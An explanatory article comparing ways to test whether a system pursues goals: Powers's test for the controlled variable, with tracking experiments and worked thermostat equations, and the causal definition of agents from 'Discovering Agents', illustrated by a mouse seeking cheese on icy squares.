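# Three intervention tests for agency: the test for the controlled variable, the causal definition of agents, and perturbation measures of goal-directedness

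## What do the three kinds of test try to find out?

An intervention test for agency is an experiment to find out whether a system pursues a goal. The experimenter changes something in the system's surroundings and watches how the system responds. Since the 1970s, researchers in psychology and AI safety have proposed several such tests, which differ in what the experimenter changes.

Whenever an open window cools a room, a thermostat set to 20 °C switches the heater on and the temperature climbs back. If an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat still switches it on when the room drops to 19 °C, and the heater stays on while the temperature keeps falling. Nothing inside the thermostat has changed. Did it ever have the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C? *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses almost exactly this case, and its answer depends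 on whether the thermostat's designers count as part of the system.

### Why a record of behaviour is not enough

A complete log of the thermostat's behavior over a winter would not settle the question, because it leaves out how the thermostat would have behaved under other conditions. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If the pipe had been wider, water would have run past the rock, whereas a plumber would have used a bigger plug.

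Describing the log in terms of goals does not help much either. Economists and AI researchers commonly picture an agent as choosing its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, to maximise a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Someone who has seen a system's behaviour can always write a utility function that fits it. For the rock, the function could give one point for every second of lying still. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that any measure of goal-directedness needs some way to avoid this trivial result. They define the utility function over outcomes in the world and exclude the system's own actions.

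### The feedback loop

Unlike the rock, the thermostat has a feedback loop. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes its parts. The perception, here the thermometer reading, is the system's internal signal for a quantity outside it. The reference level is the value at which the system keeps that quantity, and the error is the gap between the reference level and the perception. The error drives an output, here heat. The output affects the quantity, which affects the perception, closing the loop. A disturbance is any outside influence on the quantity that doesn't change how the output affects it, such as an open window or a room full of guests. Engineers call the feedback negative if the output reduces the error.

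A little algebra shows what such a loop achieves. Suppose each part simply multiplies what comes in by a constant. The product of the constants round the loop is the loop gain, *G*: roughly, how much correction comes back for each unit of error. Write *r* for the reference, *p* for the perception, and *d* for the shift that the disturbance would cause if the system did nothing. Once the loop has settled,

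*p* = (*G* × *r* + *d*) / (1 + *G*).

With no feedback, *G* is zero and the perception follows the disturbance. With a gain of 30, the disturbance has one thirty-first of the effect it would have without feedback, and the perception stays within a few per cent of the reference. Higher gain brings it closer.

In the formula, a draught changes *d*, whereas the electrician's rewiring of the heater reverses the link from output to room, which flips the sign of *G* without changing any component of the thermostat. The feedback then enlarges the error. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, points out that the steady-state algebra gives spurious answers once positive feedback passes a certain strength, because the system then oscillates without end or moves towards an extreme.

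William T. Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, drew a second reason to distrust plain observation from the same equations. In a loop with high gain, the output has to cancel the disturbance almost exactly. An observer therefore sees a lawful relation between disturbance and output and takes it for a fact about the system, when its form comes mostly from the physics of the surroundings. Powers called this the behavioral illusion. His example is a bird with eyes fixed in its head that turns its head to follow a bug. The bird's nerves could be crude and variable and its head would still track the bug precisely, because turning the head shifts the image on the retina by exactly as much as the bug's movement does, so anything that keeps the image still must turn the head by the same angle as the bug moves. An observer who sees only the precise tracking may wrongly credit it to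 finely calibrated nerves.

Correlations can even point to the wrong goal. In a computer demonstration that Powers and colleagues describe, a participant moves a slider that affects a ball's position, shape and orientation at once, while three nearly unrelated disturbances act on the same three aspects. The participant picks one aspect and holds it steady for a minute. The slider's movements correlate best with the two aspects that the participant was not controlling, because the controlled aspect barely varies.

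### Observing, setting a value, changing a mechanism

Causal modelling provides more general terms for these problems. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, relating each variable to its direct causes and to noise. A system's policy is one of these equations. Observing means reading off the values the equations produce. Intervening means replacing an equation, for instance by switching the heater on regardless of the thermometer.

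Observing and intervening can give different results when the observed events share a common cause. Heaters run and water pipes burst on cold days, so running heaters predict burst pipes, but turning the heating off would not stop the pipes from bursting. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026), on software agents built from several language-model modules, argues that hidden factors can influence both which action a module selects and what happens afterwards. A world model may then predict observed events accurately but be wrong about the effect of an action.

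The most important distinction in this subject is between intervening to set a variable's value and intervening to change its mechanism, meaning the way it depends on its direct causes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate it with a mouse on the middle of three icy squares, which chooses to go left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up where it chose to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.7 (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left with probability 0.3.

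Suppose the mouse has played many rounds and settled on going right. An experimenter could pick it up once and put it on the left square. This is an object-level intervention, which sets a variable's value on one occasion, after the policy is in place, with no chance for the mouse to prepare. The experimenter could instead start putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and let the mouse keep playing until it has had time to learn. This is a mechanism intervention, which changes how a variable depends on its causes in a way the system can find out about and respond to. Going left now wins 70 per cent of the time, as going right did before, so a mouse that goes right because of the cheese should switch, while one that goes right because of a fixed quirk of gait should not. Moving the mouse to a different square once would not distinguish these two cases.

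The draught and the rewiring differ in the same way. A draught changes the temperature without changing the heater's effect on the room, whereas the electrician's rewiring changed that effect.

### What each test changes, watches and returns

The test for the controlled variable, or disturbance test, identifies a variable that the system controls and its reference level. The experimenter disturbs a variable that the system might be controlling and watches whether the system's action cancels the disturbance. The causal definition holds that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. To apply it, the experimenter changes mechanisms, watches whether the policy changes in response, and draws a causal graph with decisions and utilities marked. The third kind of test scores how goal-directed a system is. The experimenter either knocks the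 system off course and records how reliably it still reaches a target, or checks how well a utility function predicts its actions.

The disturbance test has the simplest hypothesis of the three. *Ensoul* (2023), a proposal for self-organising low-power machines, states that if a system controls a variable, a disturbance should affect that variable less than usual. The procedure is the same for animals and devices.

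The three kinds of test produce different types of result. The test for the controlled variable identifies what a system keeps steady, such as air temperature at 20 °C. The causal definition gives a graph with a decision and a utility on it, which shows which variable responds to consequences, and to which ones. A perturbation measure gives a score, which shows neither of these things unless someone has first chosen the target or the set of utility functions to score against. Two tests can therefore both come out positive on the same system without having found the same goal in it.

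### Where the tests come from

The oldest source of these tests is control engineering. Powers and colleagues trace it to 1927, when H. S. Black of Bell Labs saw how negative feedback could make telephone amplifiers almost immune to changes in their vacuum tubes. Engineers worked out the theory over the following decade. In the 1940s, the cybernetic movement around the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied it to living things and proposed to understand goal-seeking as the correction of error. Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued in 1943 that the goal-oriented behaviour of control systems gave scientists a basis for distinguishing purposeful behaviour from other behaviour.

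Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, thinks they were right about control systems but wrong about the criterion, because behaviour can look goal-oriented without having a purpose. He cites a comparison that the psychologist William James made in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. If a card is placed in front of the magnet, the filings stop at the card, but if a wall blocks Romeo, he finds a way over or around it. The difference shows only when there is an obstacle. James had the idea of a perturbation test well before anyone had a theory of how a physical system could pass one.

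Powers supplied that theory for psychology. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, he had worked closely with negative feedback devices during and after the Second World War, and when he read the cyberneticists he concluded that their ideas needed to be applied differently. In an engineer's diagram, the reference enters from outside because a person turns the dial. Powers objected that life scientists saw the arrow marked "input" and mistook it for a stimulus. He argued that in an organism the reference arises inside, that nobody else can set it directly, and that "purpose" is just another name for the reference.

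Powers outlined the disturbance test in a 1973 article in *Science*, reprinted in his *Living Control Systems* (1989). He was arguing against behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour as responses to stimuli. A pigeon that has learned to walk a figure of eight places its feet differently on every lap, and its steps vary even more if someone tips the cage, yet the figure stays the same. "Variable acts produce a constant result", Powers wrote, and he recommended concluding that the acts vary *in order to* produce it.

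The causal definition comes from philosophy. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the view that people may ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. Kenton and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that agents act for reasons, and restate it as a claim about what a system would do if the world worked differently. They accept that their definition can be read as an elaboration of the intentional stance or of the cybernetic view, or as an alternative to both. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, stay closer to Dennett's wording and measure how much ascribing goals to a system helps predict its behavior.

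Perturbation measures are closer to James's card and wall. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) looks for systems that move towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, and keep doing so when something interferes. A more recent proposal, *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), treats a system and its environment as two interacting parts and perturbs each to see its effect on the other. It ties agency to properties of that exchange, such as how lopsided it is and how long it lasts.

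### Five systems to compare

Five simple systems, most of them from this literature, give the tests common ground.

- A rock in a pipe. It blocks the flow, senses nothing and never does anything different.
- A ball in a bowl, a small version of the ball in a valley from *The ground of optimization*. Nudge it and it rolls back to the bottom. Gravity and the shape of the bowl do all the work, and there is no sensor and no reference signal anywhere.
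- A thermostat, before and after the electrician's visit. It has a complete feedback loop, and behind it stand designers who chose how to wire it.
- A mouse seeking cheese. Over repeated rounds it can learn how the ice and the cheese behave. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use there is no ice, and the mouse sees which side the cheese is on before it moves.
- A trained network. In reinforcement learning, a training process adjusts a neural network's parameters so that its actions earn more reward. When the training ends the parameters stop changing, and what remains is a fixed-weight policy. The network can still react to whatever it observes, but it has to do so with the parameters that training left it.

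## How does the test for the controlled variable work?

Someone who wants to know what a thermostat controls can start by guessing that it is the air temperature in the room. The disturbance test is a way of trying to prove that guess wrong. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, gives the most basic version, which comes from the psychologist Philip Runkel and has five steps:

1. Guess which variable the system controls, preferably as a formula that gives the variable a number.
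2. Apply disturbances that ought to move the variable if nothing controls it.
3. Measure how far it actually moves.
4. If it moves about as far as expected, drop the guess and start again with a new one.
5. If none of the disturbances has its expected effect, conclude that the variable is under control.

Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, illustrates the test with the hypothesis that beavers build dams to silence the sound of running water. An experimenter could amplify that sound through a loudspeaker near a beaver. If the noise reaching the beaver stays loud, the experimenter rejects the hypothesis, but if the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise is gone, the experimenter keeps it for now. Nobody had run this test systematically on dam building when Marken wrote, though he cites observations consistent with the hypothesis.

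To work out the expected effect, the experimenter has to know enough physics to predict how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the disturbance. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, asks for a visible mechanism by which the disturbance should reach the variable. If someone opens a window in the house next door and the room stays at 20 °C, this is not evidence that the thermostat is controlling the temperature, because the window has no way to affect the room.

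Using more than one kind of disturbance also helps. A heater wired to an outdoor thermometer could keep a room's temperature steady in cold weather by calculating how much heat each outdoor temperature requires, but it would not adjust when a crowd of guests warmed the room. A thermostat responds to both the cold and the guests because it senses the room's temperature. Kennaway considers it a common mistake to think that control systems work by sensing disturbances and calculating how to counteract them. A system that worked that way would not counteract a disturbance it failed to sense.

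### Checking what holds the variable steady

A variable can stay steady without being controlled. A nail holds a board in place against many forces, but Kennaway doesn't count it as a control system, because a control system uses a source of energy to act against the disturbance. So when a variable stays steady despite a disturbance, the experimenter looks for something else whose change opposed the disturbance. In the heated room, the heater's output rose as the draught came in, so that output is probably the system's action.

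The next step is to check whether the system can sense the variable, which is often harder. Kennaway remarks that it is easy to demonstrate that mammals control their deep body temperature, but less easy to find the mechanism that senses it. The guess about which variable is controlled may also be slightly wrong. If someone puts a candle next to a thermostat, the furnace cuts back and the rest of the room gets colder, because the thermostat controls the temperature of its own sensor. That temperature is normally so close to the room's that nobody notices the difference. An observer who saw only that the furnace slowed down whenever the candle was lit might wrongly conclude that the system detects candles.

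The equations for a feedback loop imply a check on the loop itself, which Runkel's five steps don't include. Cutting the loop anywhere reduces its gain to zero, so the disturbance should then have its full effect. The experimenter can block the action by fixing the heater at its present output, or block the sensing by sealing the thermometer in a box that stays at 20 °C. If the room now cools as far as physics predicts, the thermostat was holding the temperature steady.

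With animals and people, blocking a single action may not be enough. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, point out that a person can control the light reaching the eye with the muscles of the iris, but also by turning away, moving into the shade or putting on sunglasses. If an experimenter paralysed the iris, the person could still keep the light steady. So if a variable stays stable after one action is blocked, the system may still be controlling it.

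### A worked example

A simple model of the heated room shows what numbers to expect. Let *q* be the room temperature, *o* the heater's output, and *d* the combined effect of everything else, all in degrees. Then

*q* = *b* × *o* + *d*,

where *b* is the number of degrees by which one unit of output warms the room. Here *b* is 1; the electrician's rewiring would make it negative. The heater adjusts its output at a rate proportional to the error:

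d*o*/d*t* = *κ*(*r* − *q*).

The reference level *r* is 20 °C, and *κ* (kappa), which sets how fast the system responds, is 1 per minute. A real thermostat usually switches its heater on and off, so this model is a smoothed version.

Suppose that it is 0 °C outside and the heater is contributing 20 degrees. Someone opens a window, which would lower the room by 5 degrees if the heater stayed as it was. For simplicity, the drop happens at once. From then on *d* is constant, so the temperature changes only because the output does, at the rate *bκ*(*r* − *q*). The error therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, which makes it an exponential decay:

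*r* − *q* = 5e^(−*bκt*).

| Minutes after the window opens | Room with the heater fixed | Room with the loop working | Heater's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 °C | 15 °C | 20 degrees |
| 1 | 15 °C | 18.2 °C | 23.2 degrees |
| 2 | 15 °C | 19.3 °C | 24.3 degrees |
| 3 | 15 °C | 19.75 °C | 24.75 degrees |

After three minutes the error is 5e^(−3), or about 0.25 degrees, compared with 5 degrees if nothing had opposed the disturbance. An experimenter who measured after ten seconds would have found an error of 4.2 degrees and might well have ruled out temperature as the controlled variable.

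The heater in this loop keeps changing its output until no error is left, so the temperature at which the room eventually settles is the reference level. A loop whose output is a multiple of the error would not remove the error completely.

### Why correlations mislead

Looking for control in a long record of temperatures and heating bills would be much easier than doing the experiment. Kennaway, a computer scientist, simulated the loop above to show what such a record would contain. He kept *b* at 1 and the reference level constant, made the response very fast (*κ* was 100 per second), and let the disturbance wander smoothly over a timescale of about a second. The run covered 1,000 simulated seconds.

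The only strong correlation was between the output and the disturbance, at −0.999, although neither acts directly on the other. The disturbance acts directly on the controlled variable, but their correlation was 0.043. The controlled variable and the output act directly on each other, but their correlation was 0.002. In runs of this kind, a correlation weaker than about 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero.

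The controlled variable barely varies, which is part of the explanation here as it was in the slider demonstration. The rest follows from calculus. The output changes at a rate proportional to the error. For any smooth quantity *x*, the product of *x* and its rate of change, added up over time, equals half the difference between the final and initial values of *x*². If the output ends where it began, this total is zero, and so is the correlation between the output and the error. Collecting more data does not help, because the true correlation is zero.

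Methods that infer causes from observational data commonly assume faithfulness, which means roughly that causation comes with correlation. Exceptions should be rare coincidences in which two influences cancel exactly. But a control system cancels influences systematically, and Kennaway finds that the cancelling persists when the parameters change. He concludes that no method that needs faithfulness can be applied to such systems. By contrast, when a force pushes a ball in a bowl and varies slowly enough for the ball to settle as it moves, both the ball's displacement and the restoring pull of gravity are proportional to the force.

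A further simulation splits the disturbance into a part that an observer can measure and an unnoticed part that makes up a tenth of the disturbance's variance. When every influence is measured, output and disturbance add up to the controlled variable, so the correlation between their sum and the controlled variable is 1. When the unnoticed part is left out of the sum, the correlation falls to 0.13. The controlled variable moves so little that even a minor unknown influence is far larger than its movements, and this gap widens as the system controls better.

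The experimenter has to apply the disturbance, or at least know it, because only someone who knows *d* can calculate how far the variable should have moved without control. A room that stayed at 20 °C all winter may have a good thermostat, or it may be deep in a cellar where the temperature never changes. Natural disturbances will do if someone can quantify them, and Mansell and Carey allow for this in their conditions for a good experiment. They also want measurements that don't themselves disturb the system.

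Even when the disturbance is known, its correlation with the system's actions shows only that the system is opposing something. The experimenter still has to find the variable that did not move. Mansell and Carey write that a high correlation between a disturbance and a person's actions against it can identify the controlled variable, but Marken had already rejected a version of that claim, and he seems right. A heater placed beside a thermostat makes the furnace cut back, but a furnace that controlled humidity could respond in the same way, since warming the air also dries it.

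### Experiments with people

The patterns in Kennaway's simulations also appear when people do simple tasks at a screen. In a compensatory tracking task, a participant uses a handle or a mouse to keep a cursor on a fixed target while a computer applies a disturbance that moves the cursor. The participant can see the cursor but not the disturbance. In Powers's version, the correlation between cursor and handle was close to zero, and the correlation between handle and disturbance was about −0.99.

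To test whether some subtler feature of the cursor's movement was guiding the hand, Marken used the same disturbance on two separate trials in 1980. The participants made nearly identical hand movements both times. If some pattern in the cursor's movement had caused the hand movements, that pattern should also have been nearly identical on both trials, but the cursor's movements were not highly correlated.

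In a more recent run, which Marken reports as typical, one participant tracked for 60 seconds and kept the cursor an average (root-mean-square) distance of 10.6 pixels from the target, about 1 per cent of the cursor's possible range. Marken then compared two models of the mouse movements. A model in which the cursor's position simply causes the movement explained 5 per cent of the variance in the movements, or 12 per cent when he allowed for a delay of 600 milliseconds. A control model with a reference level of zero explained 99 per cent.

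The participant had been told to keep the cursor on the target, so the experimenter already knew what they were controlling. A sceptic could also say that the task was a closed loop by design, so the simple causal model was bound to fail. Marken answered with a task that looks open-loop. The cursor turned blue or yellow at random, and the participant had to move it to an upper target for blue and a lower one for yellow. Moving the mouse had no effect on the colour. The causal model and the control model each explained 91 per cent of the variance. When Marken added a disturbance to the cursor's position, the control model still explained 87 per cent, but the causal model explained only 47 per cent.

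The two models were indistinguishable until somebody disturbed the cursor, which is the best argument in these studies for running the test. The size of the gap between them deserves less weight, because the causal model could use only the colour. A causal model that could also use the cursor's visible position would presumably have done better, but it would have been close to a control model.

In another of Marken's demonstrations, a computer identifies which of three figures on a screen a person is controlling. The same mouse moves all three, but each also has its own slowly changing disturbance. The person privately chooses one figure and steers it along any path, which cancels the disturbance only for that figure. The computer continually calculates how strongly each figure's position correlates with its disturbance over the last 200 samples, and picks the figure whose correlation is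 clearly the lowest.

Marken had six people compete with the computer, over 20 trials each, while he steered. Four did no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time, and the other two were right on about 65 per cent of trials. The comparison favoured the computer, since Marken deliberately steered along arbitrary paths and the observers could neither see nor change the disturbances.

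### Two candidates that move together

Catching a ball is a harder case because several plausible variables change at the same time. Researchers broadly agree that a fielder running for a fly ball keeps some aspect of the ball's image steady, but disagree about which. One proposal is that fielders run so that the image traces a straight line, and another is that they cancel its acceleration. Marken proposes that they control its velocity.

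Dennis Shaffer and colleagues tested the straight-line hypothesis on dogs catching Frisbees, whose flight is highly irregular. If a dog were controlling the straightness of the image's path, it should have run so that the path stayed straight despite the Frisbee's swerves. Video of the catches showed paths that were far from straight, as expected if the dogs were not controlling straightness, so the guess failed. Shaffer's team went back to the first step and suggested a series of straight segments instead. This hypothesis fits the data, but it is looser and would be harder to refute with a disturbance.

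Velocity and acceleration are harder to separate, because it is difficult to disturb one without disturbing the other. Shaffer, Marken and two colleagues therefore built a simulated pursuer for each hypothesis and compared both with people chasing toy helicopters on erratic flights. The simulation that controlled velocity explained 93 per cent of the variance in the pursuers' movements, and the one that controlled acceleration explained 75 per cent. Marken was testing his own theory against a rival, and he says the question needs more tests with different disturbances.

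Even a tracking task can have two candidates for the controlled variable. Suppose the target moves up and down and the cursor sits some way to its side. A participant who keeps the two level could be controlling the vertical distance between them or the angle of the line that joins them. Every movement of the target disturbs both, and both are zero when the cursor is level. Marken argues that people control the angle. To tell the two variables apart, he varied the horizontal gap, which affects the angle but not the vertical distance. As the gap widened, the two participants tracked less accurately. A simulation that controlled the angle showed the same decline, but one that controlled the distance did not.

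The distance hypothesis could still be right if people see vertical distance less sharply across a wide gap. With a suitable blind zone for each gap, the distance simulation matched the participants' overall accuracy too, but it followed their moment-to-moment movements less closely. The experimenter is now comparing models, so the result depends on which models someone thought to build.

### Speed, strength and other sources of error

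A control system can fail the test because the experimenter disturbs it too quickly. In the worked example, suppose a regular disturbance would swing the room temperature 5 degrees either way without a thermostat. If each full swing takes an hour, the loop holds the room within about 0.5 degrees of the reference. With a ten-minute swing the temperature strays by 2.7 degrees, and with a one-minute swing by 4.9. Kennaway also simulated disturbances ten times faster than the loop could settle, and in two of his systems the output then correlated with no other variable.

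Making the loop respond faster is not always possible. If heat takes time to reach the thermometer, Kennaway's loop is stable only if *κ* is below about one divided by the delay. With a two-minute delay, *κ* therefore cannot be much above 0.5 per minute. It is worth trying slow disturbances before concluding that an unfamiliar system controls nothing.

The disturbance must also be small enough for the system to cancel. If the heater can add only 3 more degrees of warmth, a 5-degree disturbance leaves the room 2 degrees too cold for as long as the window stays open. Kennaway argues more generally that an object-level intervention that sets a controlled variable to a chosen value has to overpower the system, which pushes it into a state where it may no longer work normally. An intervention that fails to overpower the system only adds another disturbance. That suits the disturbance test, which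 calls for a small push that the system can cancel.

Another mistake is to credit the wrong system with control. If a flatmate shuts the window whenever the room cools, the temperature is under control even if the thermostat is broken. Holding the heater's output constant would reveal this, since the room would still stay warm. When two systems share control, blocking one may weaken the stability without ending it. Suppose that two identical heaters, each with a *κ* of 0.5 per minute, together produce the recovery in the table. With one of them blocked, the error after three minutes is 1.1 degrees instead of 0.25. The test can also give a reference level that neither system has. If a heater set to 22 °C and an equally fast cooler set to 18 °C share the room, it settles at 20 °C until one of them reaches its limit, and the test would identify 20 °C as the reference level during that time.

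The reference level can also change during the test. Suppose a thermostat is programmed to drop to 17 °C at ten in the evening, and the experimenter opens the window at the same time. The prediction was 15 °C without control and 20 °C with it, but the room settles at 17 °C, which looks like weak control at the old setting. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter should repeat the disturbance at random times and in both directions, and check whether the variable follows the disturbance rather than whether it stays constant. When Kennaway let the reference level vary as much as the disturbance, the controlled variable had a correlation of 0.998 with the reference and −0.03 with the disturbance, so it was under control throughout even though it moved constantly. The computer that picked out the steered figure on Marken's screen also relied on the fact that a controlled variable can move without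 following the disturbance.

According to Marken, reference levels in living things change all the time, because people adjust some goals to achieve others. He therefore warns against ruling out a variable after a single failed test, which makes the fourth of Runkel's steps too strict as it stands. For example, a person who does nothing when someone else behaves coldly may not care about intimacy, or may want very little of it with the other person and so have no need to correct for the coldness. Marken suggests disturbing the variable in the other direction. If the other person becomes inviting and the first one backs away, the first may be controlling intimacy after all.

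## How does the causal definition identify an agent?

Kenton and colleagues test for agency by changing mechanisms instead of disturbing variables. After many such changes, the experimenter can draw a graph of what responds to what, then use a simple rule to identify the decisions, the goals they serve and the number of agents. The experimenter still has to choose the variables, but doesn't have to guess in advance which of them belong to an agent.

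### Variables and their mechanisms

The graph comes from a causal model with two layers, which Kenton and colleagues call a mechanised structural causal model. The lower layer contains ordinary variables, whose values can differ from one occasion to the next. In the upper layer, each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its direct causes. The mouse on the icy squares has three of each:

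| Ordinary variable | Its mechanism |
|---|---|
| The direction the mouse chooses | The mouse's policy |
| The square where it ends up | The chance of slipping, 0.25 |
| Whether it gets the cheese | The chance that the cheese is on the right, 0.9 |

In the lower layer, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Each mechanism affects its own variable. One mechanism can also affect another, although researchers who infer causes from data commonly assume that this never happens. For example, the relation between altitude and air temperature is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one.

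A mouse that learns breaks this assumption. Its policy, the mechanism behind its choice, depends on the ice and on where the cheese usually is, so an arrow runs to the policy from each of these mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods that assume independent mechanisms suit only data from systems without agents, which probably excludes sociological data.

The two-layer graph comes from game theory. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, uses it for games in which the modeller already knows which variables are decisions and which are utilities. Kenton and colleagues remove those labels and try to recover them by experiment. Arrows can form a loop between mechanisms, though not between ordinary variables. For example, two shopkeepers can each set prices by a policy that responds to the other's policy.

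### Changing a mechanism and measuring the response

The mouse plays many rounds and can revise its policy between them. After a change to the ice or the cheese, the experimenter waits for the mouse's learning to settle, then measures the new policy by counting how often the mouse goes each way. An exact measurement would take infinitely many rounds.

The arrow from the cheese to the policy can seem to point backwards in time, because the mouse gets the cheese after it chooses. Kenton and colleagues use a gambler's problem to show where such an arrow comes from. In this problem, an algorithm repeatedly pulls one of several levers and receives a payout.

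The full graph covers two rounds. Each round has a lever, a payout, a policy for choosing the lever and a mechanism that sets the payout. The second round's policy depends on the first round's lever and payout. When we leave that lever and payout out of the graph, a direct arrow from the first payout mechanism to the second policy replaces the path through the first payout. We then merge the two payout mechanisms into one variable and the two policies into another. The experimenter sets a merged variable by setting it in both rounds, and observes it by looking at the second round. The merged graph has an arrow from the payout mechanism to the policy, which represents what the algorithm learned in the earlier round.

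Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a discussion of it that he wished the paper had given this construction more prominence, because it naturally divides variables into ordinary variables and mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that the paper never defines a mechanism. The construction also relies on the policy staying fixed within a round. A reader of the paper's online summary pointed out that some agents, including people, can change their policy after a single event. For example, someone who slips once may see the ice and immediately plan a different route, in which case an intervention meant for one round also changes the policy.

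### Which changes should make the mouse switch?

If *s* is the chance of slipping and *c* the chance that the cheese is on the right, a mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

(1 − *s*) × *c* + *s* × (1 − *c*).

Choosing left succeeds in all the other cases, so the mouse should go right whenever this number is above one half.

| Chance of slipping | Chance of cheese on the right | Success going right | Better choice |
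|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.55 | Right |

A mouse that learns of a change in either the cheese or the ice should switch sides. For example, if the floor sends it the wrong way three times out of four, it should aim away from the cheese. If both change at once, it should keep its old policy, so an experimenter who only changed both together could miss that the mouse responds to either. In the last row, moving the cheese from 0.9 to 0.6 makes going right less rewarding, but it is still the better choice, so a mouse that keeps going right has not failed the test.

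### Algorithm 1: finding the arrows

Kenton and colleagues turn this kind of experiment into a procedure, which they call leave-one-out causal discovery. To test whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter fixes every other variable by intervention, sets the suspected cause to different values, and compares the resulting distributions of the suspected effect. If the distributions differ for any pair of values, under any way of fixing the other variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first variable to the second.

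The mouse example has six variables, which make 30 ordered pairs to check, and the number grows quickly in larger models. Seven pairs get an arrow. Two of these arrows are the ordinary links from choice to position and from position to cheese, and three connect each mechanism with its own variable. The last two run from the ice and from the cheese's location to the policy. There is no arrow from the mouse's choice to the cheese, because the choice doesn't affect the cheese once the experimenter has fixed the mouse's position.

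The experimenter has to repeat the test with the other variables fixed at different values. Suppose the chance of slipping were 0.5 while the experimenter moved the cheese. Both directions would then succeed half the time wherever the cheese was, so even a perfectly rational mouse would have no reason to change direction.

Fixing the other variables also avoids the misleading correlations that Kennaway found in feedback loops. For instance, the experimenter finds the arrow from the disturbance to the temperature after fixing the heater's output.

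### Two cuts to find what the mouse cares about

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, although the mouse presumably cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To separate goals from means, Algorithm 1 goes on to label some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal edges. Take an arrow from the mechanism of a possible goal to the mechanism of a possible decision. It is terminal if the response

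1. continues when nothing depends on the possible goal any more, and
2. stops when nothing depends on the possible decision any more.

The experimenter creates these conditions by cutting links. To cut the link from position to cheese, for instance, the experimenter could toss a coin after every round and give the mouse cheese on heads, wherever the mouse is standing. The mouse must have time to learn about the cut, because otherwise it would keep its old policy.

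The first candidate for a goal is the mouse's position. When the coin determines who gets cheese, the mouse gains nothing by ending up on one square rather than the other, so it has no reason to change its policy if the experimenter makes the floor more slippery. Because its policy no longer responds to the ice, the arrow fails condition 1, and the mouse values its position only as a means. A mouse that liked the right-hand square for its warmth would still adjust to the ice, so its position would count as a goal.

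The other candidate is getting the cheese. Nothing else in the model depends on it, so there is nothing to cut for condition 1, and the mouse still responds when the cheese moves. For condition 2, the experimenter can carry the mouse to the right-hand square in every round, whichever way it chose. The mouse then gets the cheese with probability 0.9, or 0.1 if the cheese has moved. Its choice affects neither probability, so it no longer has a reason to respond to the cheese's location. Both conditions hold, so the arrow from the cheese to the policy is terminal.

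Condition 2 rules out cases where something other than a goal changes the mouse's behaviour. Suppose the cold that makes the floor icy also stiffens one of the mouse's legs, so that it turns left more often. Its choices would respond to the ice even with the coin handing out the cheese, which satisfies condition 1. But the stiff leg would also make the mouse turn left when its choices had no effect on anything, so condition 2 fails and the experimenter does not mistake the limp for a preference.

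### Algorithm 2: from arrows to agents

Once the terminal edges are known, no more experiments are needed. Algorithm 2 labels a variable as a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or through other decisions and utilities, belong to the same agent.

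The mouse has a single terminal edge, from the cheese to the policy. Its choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is a chance variable. A chain of ordinary physical causes has no arrows between mechanisms, so the algorithm finds no agent. The same is true of the rock in the pipe and of a thermostat considered without its designers.

The output is a game graph, the standard diagram of who decides what, with what information and for what purpose. Kenton and colleagues also give a third algorithm that starts from a game graph instead and determines which mechanisms should affect which policies. It draws an arrow to a decision's policy from any mechanism that could change which policy is best.

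### What the correctness theorem assumes

Theorem 1 in *Discovering Agents* states that the first two algorithms recover the true game graph under five assumptions. In plain words:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions can affect its utilities, and the terminal edges of different agents never join up.
2. Every agent responds optimally to every combination of mechanism interventions, whatever it has observed.
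3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks among them in the same fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The proof starts with a path from a decision to one of the agent's utilities. Assumption 5 lets the experimenter make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the agent receives 1 if it chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0. The agent then chooses 1, by assumption 2. If the experimenter reverses the last link, the agent switches to 0, which reveals the arrow. When the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, all policies become equally good. The agent then keeps the same policy whatever happens to the utility, by assumption 3, so the arrow keeps its terminal label.

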